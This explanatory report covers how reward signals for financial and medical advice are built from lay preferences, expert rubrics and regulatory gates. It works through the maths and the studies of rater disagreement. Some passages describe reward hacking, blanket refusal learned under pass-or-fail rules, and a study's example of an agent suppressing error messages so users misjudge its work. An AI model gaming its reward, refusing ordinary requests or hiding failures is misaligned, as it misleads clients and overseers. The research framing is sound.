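# Building Reward Signals for Specialised Advice from Expert Judgement and Regulatory Rules

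## Reward signals and the problem of specialised advice

A reward signal is a score that a training process gives to a language model's answers and tries to increase. Developers use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text. If the assistant answers questions about medicines, tenancy agreements or pensions, the score has to reflect how good the advice is, and someone has to decide what counts as good. Developers draw mainly on the preferences of ordinary raters, the judgement of professionals in the field, and written rules such as statutes, clinical guidelines and company policies. These sources reflect different standards, so two copies of the same model can learn to give different advice if they are trained on different sources.

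### From text predictor to adviser

A pretrained model continues the text it is given. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling act and plant breeders' rights. The model had the relevant knowledge but had not learned to answer a question and stop.

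Developers first instil that habit by having the model imitate examples of questions and answers. They then train it further by scoring its own answers. Suppose a woman of 62 asks whether she should move her whole pension into one technology fund. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes several answers, and each answer receives a score. The training algorithm slightly adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. The process repeats with many thousands of questions, and the scores determine how the policy learns to give advice.

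Methods differ mostly in how they score answers. A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a rater's judgement of which is better. One answer to the pension question might open with encouragement and name three popular funds, while the other asks when she plans to draw the money. Raters cannot read every answer that a policy generates in training, so developers use the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that predicts the score a rater would give. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, describe it as a proxy for human preferences. If raters kept choosing answers that ask when she plans to draw the money, the reward model will score such questions highly in conversations that no rater has seen. It will also score longer answers highly if raters kept choosing those.

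A rubric replaces the bare choice with a list of weighted criteria, often written for a single prompt. In their survey of the method, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) require the criteria to be explicit and separate enough for a judge to check each one independently. An answer meets a presence-based criterion by including something, such as an explanation of why a single fund is risky close to retirement, and an absence-based criterion by avoiding something, such as a promised return. A language model, called the judge model, receives the answer and the criteria and decides whether the answer meets each one. For the pension question, it might find that the answer explains the risk and does not promise a return.

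A rule-based reward depends on whether the answer follows stated rules. Ordinary code can check that a fixed risk warning appears, but a judge model is needed to check whether the answer recommended a product before finding out anything about the client's finances. A developer can also make a rule into a gate, so that breaking it sets the whole reward to zero. If the gate forbids guaranteeing returns, an answer that guarantees a fund will double receives a reward of zero, however clear and kind the rest of it is.

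Many of the recent experiments use the scores to update the model through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced for mathematics. An older algorithm, PPO, uses an extra model, the critic, to estimate the expected score. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of answers to the same question. If sixteen answers to the pension question average half marks, GRPO makes the answers above half more likely and those below it less likely. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied almost exactly this procedure to medical and scientific questions. The policy, a small open model with seven billion parameters, wrote sixteen answers to each question, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini marked them against a rubric, and GRPO updated the policy.

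Training a policy too hard against an imperfect score leads to reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it should stand for stays flat or falls. A reward model learns from the kinds of answers its raters compared, so its scores for unfamiliar answers are unreliable. A policy trained to maximise those scores will sooner or later produce such answers. For example, it might learn that a paragraph urging the reader to see a professional raises the score of almost any reply, and add one even when the question is what a standing order is.

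Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied one at every token (a word or piece of a word) to limit over-optimisation of their reward model. The penalty slows the drift but doesn't fix the flaws in the score, and a small change of habit, such as adding one stock sentence of caution, may incur very little penalty. Ouyang and colleagues also found that training on preferences lowered performance on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. They greatly reduced this drop by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training.

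### Why advice is hard to score

Someone who asks whether a drug is safe with their blood pressure tablets usually lacks the knowledge to tell a correct answer from a confident wrong one, whereas someone who asks for a poem can tell whether they like it.

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory study with 64 participants. Each participant played an invented investor, discussed a series of stocks with a language-model adviser and rated the stocks. A financial expert had scored how well each stock suited that investor. Some participants compared an extroverted adviser with a conscientious one. They were more satisfied with the extroverted adviser and reported more emotional trust in it, although its advice was worse. The study was small, and participants may have been less careful because their own savings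 were not at stake. But a developer who had used those satisfaction scores as a reward would have trained the model to behave more like the worse adviser.

Another difficulty is that an answer is scored within seconds, while the harm may take years to appear. A client learns of a missed legal deadline when the claim fails, and a saver finds out at retirement that their savings rate was too low. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) combines survey responses with simulations to study the effects of following a model's advice over a life cycle, but raters have no simulation to consult. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI at first had raters mark outputs as "potentially harmful", then dropped the label because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They did collect narrower yes-or-no labels, including one for harmful advice. During training they put helpfulness to the user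 first, and they told raters to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. That ordering matters a good deal for advice, because the most welcome answer is often not the safest one.

In mathematics or programming, a developer can compare an answer with the known result or run the code. Researchers call the resulting signals verifiable rewards, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that their usefulness depends on having a ground truth to check against. Some advice can be checked this way, such as a maximum dose, a filing date or the annual limit on pension contributions, but much of it cannot be checked so directly. Whether the woman of 62 should move her pension depends on her debts, her health, her husband's income and how she would react to a sudden market fall, and two competent advisers could disagree about it without either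 making a mistake. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that models' recommendations broadly followed established financial principles but were less reliable on the subtler parts of household planning, which depend more on context.

Finally, the law governs professional advice, and advisers' duties often concern what they did before answering. *One Size Fits None* (2026) explains that financial suitability standards require an adviser to assess both a client's willingness to take risk and their capacity for it, meaning their resources, time horizon and need for ready cash. The models in that study based their allocations mainly on self-reported risk tolerance, which investors overstate in rising markets and understate after losses. An answer that follows the client's stated wishes may well seem attentive to an ordinary rater but still be unsuitable under the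 standard a human adviser has to meet.

### Who judges, and what happens to the judgement

A lay rater is an annotator, usually a crowd worker, hired without a qualification in the subject of the answer. A domain expert has professional training in that subject, like a physician who reads answers about drug interactions. Written rules involve no annotator during scoring, though people had to draft them and turn them into checks. A developer faces the same four decisions with any of these sources.

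| Decision | Lay raters | Domain experts | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Contractors, crowd workers, sometimes users | Physicians, lawyers, financial advisers | Legislators, regulators or company staff, in advance |
| What they answer | Which answer is better? | Which answer is better, or what must a good answer contain and avoid? | What must every answer do, and what must none do? |
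| How judgements combine | A reward model fits many choices at once | Weights on criteria; discussion or voting where experts differ | A sum of rules kept, or a gate |
| What applies them at scale | The reward model | A judge model with a rubric, or a reward model | Code or a judge model |

The columns can mix. Experts can choose between pairs, and a rubric can take its criteria from a statute.

To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, screened partly for skill at spotting harmful outputs. They acknowledged that the method aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly these contractors and the researchers themselves. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted the other contractors' choices almost as accurately (69.6%) as those of the group they were trained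 on (72.4%). One contractor can therefore largely stand in for another, but these figures don't measure whether a contractor can stand in for a specialist such as a cardiologist.

The question put to the judge also limits what the reward can contain. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives shown. Every answer in the comparison may be wrong, and the model still learns from the choice, which is a problem for advice on drug doses but hardly matters for poems. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, observes that a bare choice is also ambiguous when the answers differ in several respects, because the record does not show whether accuracy or tone decided it. The survey also reports that in a public dataset where raters had given choices,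 scores and written comments, the choices alone held most of the information needed to recover the overall preference. That is a good reason to collect simple pairs if the overall preference is the target, but a much weaker one if the developer wants to know whether an answer left out a drug interaction.

Combining judgements on several criteria means deciding how far meeting one can make up for missing another. These trade-offs are implicit in a reward model's parameters, whereas a rubric makes them explicit. In one version of their reward, Gunjal and colleagues gave an essential criterion a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3, with 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. In another, they gave the judge model the whole rubric and asked it for a single score out of ten. Under a weighted sum, meeting enough optional criteria can make up for missing an essential one, unless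 the essential criterion is a gate that every response must pass.

Human feedback is expensive. Lambert describes a six-week contract for preference data at roughly $500,000 as a smaller one, and Chen and colleagues call prohibitive cost the fundamental limitation of rubrics written by human experts. A model or a program therefore does nearly all of the scoring, and experts may be involved only indirectly. In Gunjal and colleagues' main experiments, OpenAI models wrote the rubrics, with 7 to 20 criteria per question, from reference answers that served as a proxy for expert supervision. "Expert" feedback can thus mean a physician's own criteria or a language model's reading of somebody's answer, so it is worth checking which one each study used.

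### From preferences to rubrics

Learning from preferences was in use before chatbots such as ChatGPT made it famous. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used human choices between short segments of behaviour to train agents for Atari games and simulated robots. Others applied the method to text summaries, and in 2022 InstructGPT extended it to instructions of all kinds. Raters ranked four to nine answers per prompt, a reward model was trained on the rankings, and the policy was trained to score well on the reward model. People preferred the output of the smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

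Early work also used written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a language model judged harmlessness using principles written by humans, and, according to Zhong and colleagues, people judged helpfulness. Direct Preference Optimization, introduced in 2023, trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

Attention shifted to verifiable rewards in 2024, the year GRPO appeared. Their success in mathematics and code made the lack of them in other fields more noticeable. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, also from 2024, already scored answers against small yes-or-no propositions. In 2025 HealthBench supplied physician-written criteria for evaluating medical answers, and Gunjal and colleagues turned rubrics into a reward for training. Chen and colleagues date the use of rubrics as reward signals at scale to 2025 and 2026, and they see a more recent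 shift towards models that generate their own criteria. Practice is less orderly than their sequence of phases suggests, since Lambert still counts preference training among the three main methods developers use after pretraining.

Research on expert-guided rewards has only recently reached finance. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), a paper for ICAIF, a conference on AI in finance, combines input from subject-matter experts with GRPO. People already ask general-purpose models about their savings, but according to *AI Financial Advice*, the developers of these models have not explicitly optimised them to improve household financial decisions.

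### What kinds of evidence exist

Several kinds of evidence bear on how the choice of reward changes advice, and they can settle different things.

- Theory can establish what a reward is able to recover in principle, for example whether choices between pairs hold enough information to balance accuracy against reassurance. Its results depend on assumptions about how raters choose.
- Annotation studies put the same answers in front of lay raters and experts and measure where they part. They involve no training, so they leave open how much of the disagreement would reach a policy.
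- Developers' reports describe how companies recruited experts, wrote criteria and built rewards at full scale. Companies seldom change one ingredient at a time, and they choose what to publish.
- Controlled training runs start from one model and vary only the reward, which makes them the best evidence of cause and effect. Most are recent preprints on small open models.
- Over-optimisation experiments keep pushing the reward up and check the answers by some other measure. They can find the point at which a rising score stops meaning better advice.
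- Data from outcomes and from systems in use can show whether patients and clients fare better. They come closest to what matters, but deployed systems differ in so many ways that it is hard to trace a result back to the reward.

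## What preferences, expert criteria and rules can measure in theory

The training algorithm receives a reward as one number per answer, whatever the reward's source, so the simplest way to compare sources is to score the same answers with each. Suppose a retiree asks whether he should put all his savings into a leveraged fund, which uses borrowing or derivatives to multiply an index's daily movements. The policy generates three answers.

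- Answer A recommends the fund and mentions that it is risky.
- Answer B asks about his income, his debts and when he will need the money, explains that the fund resets its leverage every day, and states the risk of heavy losses.
- Answer C declines to advise him and refers him to a licensed adviser.

Few lay raters will know that a fund that triples an index's daily return does not triple its return over a year, because its leverage resets each day. If the index falls 10% on Monday and rises 11.1% on Tuesday, it is back where it started, but the fund falls 30%, rises 33.3% and ends almost 7% down. All the scores for these answers are invented, and how far real lay raters and experts disagree would have to be measured.

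### What a preference model recovers

Most reward models trained on preference pairs rest on the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Each item has a score *u*, and the difference between two scores fixes the probability that one item beats the other:

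$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(u_i - u_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. If lay raters' choices imply scores of 1.2 for answer A, 0.4 for B and −0.8 for C, then A beats B with probability σ(0.8), or 0.69. Adding ten to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the data determine the scores only up to an added constant.

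Training a reward model means adjusting its neural network *r* to minimise the average of −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)) over pairs of answers. A pair adds almost nothing to this average if the network scores the chosen answer far above the rejected one, and a lot if it scores the rejected answer higher.

The model assumes that raters' choices fit a single ordering. If A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 77% of the time, the model implies that A beats C at least 77% of the time. But raters might prefer A to B for its warmth, B to C for its substance and C to A for its caution, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Twenty answers form 190 pairs, each with its own probability, and the model has only 19 free parameters to describe them.

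*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier result that raters' choice probabilities determine the value of every outcome up to a constant. This assumes unlimited comparisons and raters who see everything relevant and choose as the formula describes. Because σ can be inverted, each probability corresponds to exactly one gap between scores, and the gaps determine the scores. However, these scores measure the quantity the raters acted on.

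### Errors that raters cannot see

Lang and colleagues then drop the assumption that raters see everything. Write *s* for what really happened and *O(s)* for the part a rater observes. The rater forms a belief *B* about what might lie behind the observation and judges by the average value *G* under that belief. Standard preference training then learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

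and a policy that maximises it is optimal at looking good. Two outcomes that look the same to the rater receive the same score, however much they differ in value.

Their cases concern software agents whose logs show the user only part of what the agent did. A lay rater can read every word of an answer about a fund, but the facts that make it true or false are not on the page, so the same mathematics applies if "observe" means "be able to take in". Suppose one version of answer A correctly says that the fund triples the index's return each day, and another wrongly says that it does so over ten years. If a correct version is worth 1 and a wrong one −3, and a rater who has never heard of the daily reset thinks each version is 90% likely to be correct, both score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6, so the error carries no penalty. If the false version also sounds simpler and more confident, it will score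 higher than the true one.

Suppose the policy that raters score highest and the policy that is truly best are each suboptimal by the other's standard. Lang and colleagues prove that, because the raters' favourite scores higher but is worse, raters must overestimate it more than the best policy or underestimate it less. They call the first case deceptive inflation. In their example, an agent suppresses the error messages from a failed installation, and a trusting user concludes that the agent never attempted it. The second case is overjustification, where the agent makes its work worse to avoid being underrated, for instance by printing a long log that the user would rather not have. Neither term requires any intention to deceive. In advice, inflation might mean leaving out a caveat that would make a client doubt the plan, and overjustification might mean padding a simple answer to show diligence.

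A developer who knew exactly what raters believe could correct for some of this. In four simulated cases where standard training missed the best policy, a learner that was given the rater's beliefs found it in three, though the paper attributes one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the rater's choices did not contain the missing information. In practice, it would be very hard to know what every contractor believes about every financial product. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains without a separate reward model, has the same problem because it fits the same choices.

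### Differences that raters rarely notice

Raters do notice some errors, some of the time. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by letting attention vary from one comparison to another. The log-odds of a choice (the logarithm of its odds, which in the Bradley-Terry model is just the gap between scores) become

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the difference in value that a rater would find after careful thought, β is the attention paid to it, and η is a default, such as a liking for the first answer shown or for a familiar format. A nearly even split can now mean that the answers are about equally good, or that one is much better and hardly anybody noticed. Bradley-Terry training reads both cases as a small difference in quality. In advice the second case is the worrying one.

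Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority of raters prefers the better answer in every pair. In one example, raters compare a careful answer, a decent one and a bad one, with 100 comparisons per pair. The careful answer beats each of the others 60 times, because its merits are subtle. The decent answer beats the bad one 88 times, because that difference is obvious. The careful answer therefore has 120 wins and the decent one has 128 (40 plus 88). A Bradley-Terry fit ranks by total wins when every pair is compared equally often, so it puts the decent answer first. The win rates come from Xing's three-item example, at one of the scales for which the paper reports the reversal.

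Collecting more labels of the same kind does not correct this ranking. Even for a single pair, where more labels can help, the number needed rises steeply as attention falls. If raters have no default and their attention β is known, identifying the better of two answers with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 3.24/(βδ)² labels, where δ is the size of the true difference. If βδ is 0.1, so that raters choose correctly 52.5% of the time, that is 324 labels. At 0.01 it is 32,400, and at zero no number is enough. Xing also proves that choices alone cannot separate value, attention and defaults, so a larger reward model trained on the same choices has the same limitation. Giving raters more time or showing them the relevant fact changes β itself.

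It is less clear how much of this occurs in practice. Xing analysed 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors choose between two models' answers. The circular part of the data, which no single score can represent, was 4.2% of the total variation, against 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). This is evidence against a single ordering of the models, but assuming one made very little difference. The data are consistent with the attention theory, but circles can also arise from pooling different voters and questions.

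Asking raters for more than a bare choice recovers some information. A rater who finds two answers equal but has to pick one adds noise whichever they pick. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* proposes labels such as "slightly better", which training might treat as a 60% preference, and reports that finer labels and a certain share of ties produced better reward models. Decision times may help too. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which people judged the angles of bars. They took 2.2 seconds over ties and 1.4 seconds over the largest differences, whereas a single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference. But a rater who has never heard of the daily reset can't mark it as "much worse", and may pass over it quickly.

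Even when raters see a difference between answers, the label doesn't record why they chose one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the ideal score as roughly a weighted sum of an answer's qualities, with weights that a Bradley-Terry model has to infer from patterns across the whole dataset.

### The weighted rubric

A rubric sets those qualities and weights down in advance. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a general formula. Each criterion *k* has a weight *w*, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge model sets *g* to 1 if the criterion's description holds of the answer and to 0 if it does not. The reward is

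$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. An answer earns the points for every good thing it does and every bad thing it avoids, as a share of all the points available. Gunjal and colleagues reach the same result by wording each pitfall positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so that all their weights are positive.

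Suppose financial advisers write this rubric for the retiree's question:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing facts | +5 | no | yes | no |
| Explains the daily reset | +4 | no | yes | no |
| States the risk | +3 | yes | yes | no |
| Recommends putting everything in | −8 | yes | no | no |
| Reward | | 3/20 = 0.15 | 20/20 = 1.0 | 8/20 = 0.4 |

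The advisers' order is B, C, A, whereas the lay order was A, B, C. The error that raters could not see now lowers an answer's score, because someone who knew about the reset wrote a criterion for it. The judge model only has to check whether an answer explains the reset, which is easier than working out that it should.

Answer C scores 0.4 only because it avoids the bad recommendation, and a blank page would score the same. The referral to a licensed adviser adds nothing to the score because no criterion mentions it. An answer could also include an invented tax exemption for retirees without losing points, because no criterion forbids it. Preference raters can at least react to something unexpected if they notice it. With a rubric, only what its writers foresaw can change the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues observed training that raised rubric scores while other judges found the answers worse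 overall.

The criteria can allow partial credit. Bansal and colleagues had a judge model mark each of four criteria 0, 1 or 2, then halved the marks and added them using weights set by experts, from 0.35 for preserving what the user wanted to know to 0.15 for clean wording. Their task was rewriting search queries, so these criteria would not suit advice, but half marks would be useful for an answer that includes a question about the retiree's income and none about his debts.

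### Rules and gates

A rule-based reward is simpler still. If an answer has to keep several rules, the reward is 1 when it keeps them all and 0 otherwise:

$$R_{\text{rule}} = \prod_k \mathbf{1}[\text{the answer keeps rule } k]$$

Gunjal and colleagues note that a pass-or-fail reward is a rubric with one criterion. Under a rule that forbids unsuitable recommendations, answer A scores 0, and answers B and C each score 1.

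A regulatory rule can catch a bad recommendation whether or not the client likes it, and the result doesn't depend on a lay rater's knowledge. But such rules set only a legal minimum, so a refusal to advise earns the same reward as good advice. A developer could add a rule that requires useful advice, but someone would have to define "useful", and the definition would soon resemble a rubric.

Using the rule as a gate keeps it absolute while leaving room for quality. The gate multiplies a quality score *Q*, such as the rubric reward:

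$$R = R_{\text{rule}} \times Q$$

For the retiree, the gated rubric gives A 0, B 1.0 and C 0.4.

### How scores become updates

GRPO turns these rewards into training pressure by comparing each answer with its group. For a group of *G* answers with rewards *r*, the advantage of answer *i* is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The advantage applies to every token of an answer, so if answer A has a positive one, its sentence about risk becomes more likely along with its recommendation. Subtracting the mean also removes the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores.

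With the three answers as one group, and the standard deviation taken over the whole group, the rewards and advantages are:

| Source | Rewards (A, B, C) | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay preferences | 1.2, 0.4, −0.8 | 1.14 | 0.16 | −1.30 |
| Expert rubric | 0.15, 1.0, 0.4 | −1.03 | 1.36 | −0.33 |
| Rule alone | 0, 1, 1 | −1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Gate and rubric | 0, 1.0, 0.4 | −1.14 | 1.30 | −0.16 |

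Even with one question and three answers, the three signals train the same policy to behave differently. The lay scores teach it to recommend the fund. The rubric teaches it to ask and explain, and slightly discourages refusal. The rule discourages the recommendation most strongly, and reinforces good advice and refusal equally. Refusals are short and easy to write, however, so they may appear in more groups of answers and receive more reinforcement overall. A policy that had learned to refuse everyone would always comply with the rule, and no group would then contain a better-scoring answer that could train it to stop refusing.

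Dividing by the standard deviation also removes information about how far apart the rewards are. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 produce the same advantages (−1.22, 0 and 1.22) as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. When answers are nearly equal, an error by the judge model on one minor criterion can therefore cause a full-sized update. Bansal and colleagues mention a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division.

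### Why a pass-or-fail reward often teaches nothing

If every answer in a group receives the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and in practice all the advantages are set to zero. The group teaches nothing. Let *p* be the probability that one answer passes. Since the policy writes the answers independently, the chance that all *G* of them pass or all of them fail is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With *p* = 0.1 and *G* = 8, this is 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, so 43% of the groups provide no signal for a question that the policy gets right one time in ten. Bansal and colleagues, who work through this case, point out that the lower the pass rate of a hard question, the less often it produces a signal. Sixteen answers per group would cut the figure to 19% but take twice as much compute to generate.

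The formula is symmetrical, so it also matters for rules that most answers already keep. When the policy keeps a rule 99 times in 100, about 92% of groups of eight are uniform. One client in a hundred is still told to put everything into the leveraged fund, and few groups contain the contrast between answers that would discourage this advice.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how often rewards differ within a group of samples in practice. For each of many general-knowledge questions, they sampled a group of eight rewritten queries from an untrained model and scored the same samples in several ways. When the reward recorded only whether the answer was found, scores differed within 6.5% of groups. A graded measure of the search results raised this to 41.4%, and adding the expert rubric brought it to about 44%, so nearly all of the gain came from grading the reward. Experts can help determine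 which answers to favour, since a reward may separate answers well and still favour the wrong ones.

A gate removes the rubric's distinctions between answers that break the rule. If all eight answers recommend the fund, all eight score zero, even if one explains the daily reset. Bansal and colleagues used softer gates, which multiply the reward by a floor instead of by zero. With a floor of 0.4, answer A would keep 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06, and a better-explained violation would keep more. The policy can then learn from differences between answers even when all of them break the rule, but the highest-scoring violation gets a positive advantage.

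### When points can buy off a violation

The gate changed little in the table because answer A had already lost eight points under the rubric. It matters more for a fourth answer, D, which asks for the facts, explains the reset, states the risk and then tells the retiree to put everything in anyway. D earns 12 of the 20 points, so it scores 0.6 against the refusal's 0.4. In a group of all four answers, D's advantage under the rubric alone is about 0.20, so training would make it more likely. The gate reduces D's score to zero and its advantage to about −0.86.

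Experts could try to prevent this with a heavier penalty. The positive criteria in this rubric are worth 12 points, so the penalty must exceed 12 before a refusal beats answer D. But if the penalty is very large, avoiding one mistake earns most of the score. With a weight of −100, the refusal scores 100/112, or 0.89, against 1.0 for the good advice. A gate avoids this problem because its effect does not depend on the size of any weight.

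The effect of a gate does depend on where zero lies. Suppose the developer adds up the signed points, giving A −5, B 12 and C 0. Without a gate, GRPO computes the same advantages as before, because within one rubric the two scales differ only by an added constant and a positive multiplier. With a gate, A, which broke the rule, rises from −5 to 0 and ties with C, the refusal. An answer that kept the rule but had a negative total for other faults would then score below one that broke it. A gated quality score should therefore never be negative, and it should give a compliant refusal more than zero if refusing is better than breaking the rule.

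### What fixed weights assume

An expert might make asking for facts worth five points and stating the risk worth three. These fixed weights express how much the expert thinks each criterion should count. When the verdicts are summed, the weights also determine how much each verdict changes the estimate of an answer's quality, regardless of how good the answer is or what the other verdicts are. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed sums can be brittle and suggested learned weights as future work.

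Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a method from educational testing. Examiners have long known that questions differ in difficulty and in how sharply they separate strong candidates from weak ones. Rubric Response Theory treats criteria in the same way. It assumes that each answer has one underlying quality *z*, and that the probability of meeting criterion *j* is

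$$P_j = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty *b* is the quality at which an answer meets the criterion half the time, and the discrimination *a* sets how steeply the probability rises there. If *b* is 1 and *a* is 2, an answer of quality 2 meets the criterion 98% of the time. If *a* is only 0.5, it does so 69% of the time, and the verdict says much less about quality.

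The reward is the value of *z* that best fits all the verdicts together, given a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. A small network predicts *a* and *b* from the wording of the prompt and the criterion, and is recalibrated on new verdicts as the policy improves. Meeting one more criterion always raises the reward, by an amount that depends on how likely the answer was to meet it. If answers of a given quality meet a criterion only 10% of the time, a pass moves the estimate nine times as strongly as a failure does. Answers with equal points can therefore receive different rewards, which leaves fewer ties for GRPO.

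If the model is right, the expected number of points still rises with quality, so the older method's weighted sum gives better answers higher scores on average, but it is noisier than necessary. Yazdani and colleagues prove that once two criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of points extracts all the available information at every level of quality. The ranking also depends on the choice of curve. With the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model, difficulty does not affect the ranking, and the newer method orders answers by a weighted sum too, with the discriminations as weights.

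The training gains were uneven. A four-billion-parameter policy trained with the method met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained with an ordinary weighted sum, averaged over four medical, scientific and general datasets. The method did 0.2 points worse on a smaller policy and 0.1 points better on a larger one from another family. Each condition had a single training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The reduction in judging looks more useful. With only the half of the criteria expected to be most informative, the method came within 0.1 points of the ordinary sum with all criteria judged.

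The model's assumptions, that all the criteria indicate one shared quality and are otherwise independent, need more scrutiny for advice than for exam-like questions. In the paper's checks, fitted quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of criteria, and similarly worded criteria remained redundant more often than expected by chance. Yazdani and colleagues limit the method to rubrics with a shared target and suggest using several targets when a rubric contains explicit trade-offs.

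Under the retiree's rubric, an answer that asks for the facts, states the risk and recommends putting everything in earns 8 points out of 20, the same as the refusal. If stating the risk and avoiding the recommendation are equally difficult and equally discriminating, the item-response model treats meeting either criterion as equal evidence of quality. Because this answer also asks for the facts, the model must rank it above the refusal. The model loses the experts' eight-point penalty for the recommendation because it estimates quality from the verdicts and has no term for how much harm a failure would do. A developer who wanted to account for both quality and harm could estimate quality this way and keep the forbidden recommendation outside the rubric, as a gate.

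## How lay raters and experts judge the same answers

In the retiree's example, which used invented scores, lay raters' favourite answer was the one financial advisers liked least. Real groups of annotators contradict each other less often, but often enough to matter. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured the difference with MultiPref, a public dataset from 2024 in which two crowd workers and two screened domain experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. The answers came from six models, and annotators could call a tie.

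Jha's main analysis covers the 2,885 answer pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The crowd workers and the experts gave different labels (first answer better, second answer better, or tie) to 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, and on 14.4% one group chose a tie while the other chose a winner.

Keeping only unanimous pairs avoids having to decide how to count split votes. Over the whole dataset, the two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time, so about half the pairs have no expert majority. If every split counts as a tie, the crowd and the experts pick opposite winners on 2.5% of all pairs. If a split goes to the first answer whenever either annotator chose it, the figure is 29.8%. Jha calls the 9.2% rate for unanimous pairs a floor because those pairs tend to be easier, but the 2.5% rate is lower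 still, so the result depends heavily on how split votes are counted.

It isn't clear how much of the difference comes from expertise. Jha also examined 246 comparisons from MT-Bench, an older set of human judgements, where the benchmark's authors and recruited experts had rated the same answers. Neither group consisted of ordinary crowd workers, yet they gave different labels to 30.5% of the pairs and named opposite winners on 8.5%. MultiPref has only two expert ratings for each pair of answers, so nobody can check how often two other experts who agreed with each other would have contradicted the first two. Some of the 9.2% may be disagreement that would arise between any two pairs of raters.

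### Why rankings hide the difference

Jha ranked six models using crowd labels and expert labels, and the order was the same with both. Changing the group of annotators typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, because the rate averages thousands of comparisons and reversals that help the model on some questions offset reversals that hurt it on others.

The identical order was also partly luck. Two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha resampled the pairs, at least one of the six models changed position in 28% of the samples. Under the same assumptions, at least one model would move 86% of the time in a table of ten models and almost 100% of the time in a table of twenty.

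Reward training uses the label on each pair of answers, not the overall ranking of the models. For example, models X and Y might answer the same 100 questions, with the crowd preferring X's answer on 55 of them. Experts might agree with the crowd on all but ten questions, preferring X on five about medicines where the crowd chose Y, and Y on five about recipes where the crowd chose X. X still wins 55, so the ranking stays the same. But a reward model learns to predict an answer's chance of winning from its content, and it would learn different predictions about medicines from the two sets of labels. A policy trained on the crowd's labels could therefore learn the wrong habit when answering questions about medicines, even though the crowd ranked the models correctly.

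This matters less if the reversals are random. A reward model in effect averages over answers with similar features, so random reversals would mostly cancel out and leave its scores less decisive. Jha's figures do not separate random reversals from systematic ones. He did not train a reward model, and he presents the effect on reward training as a conjecture.

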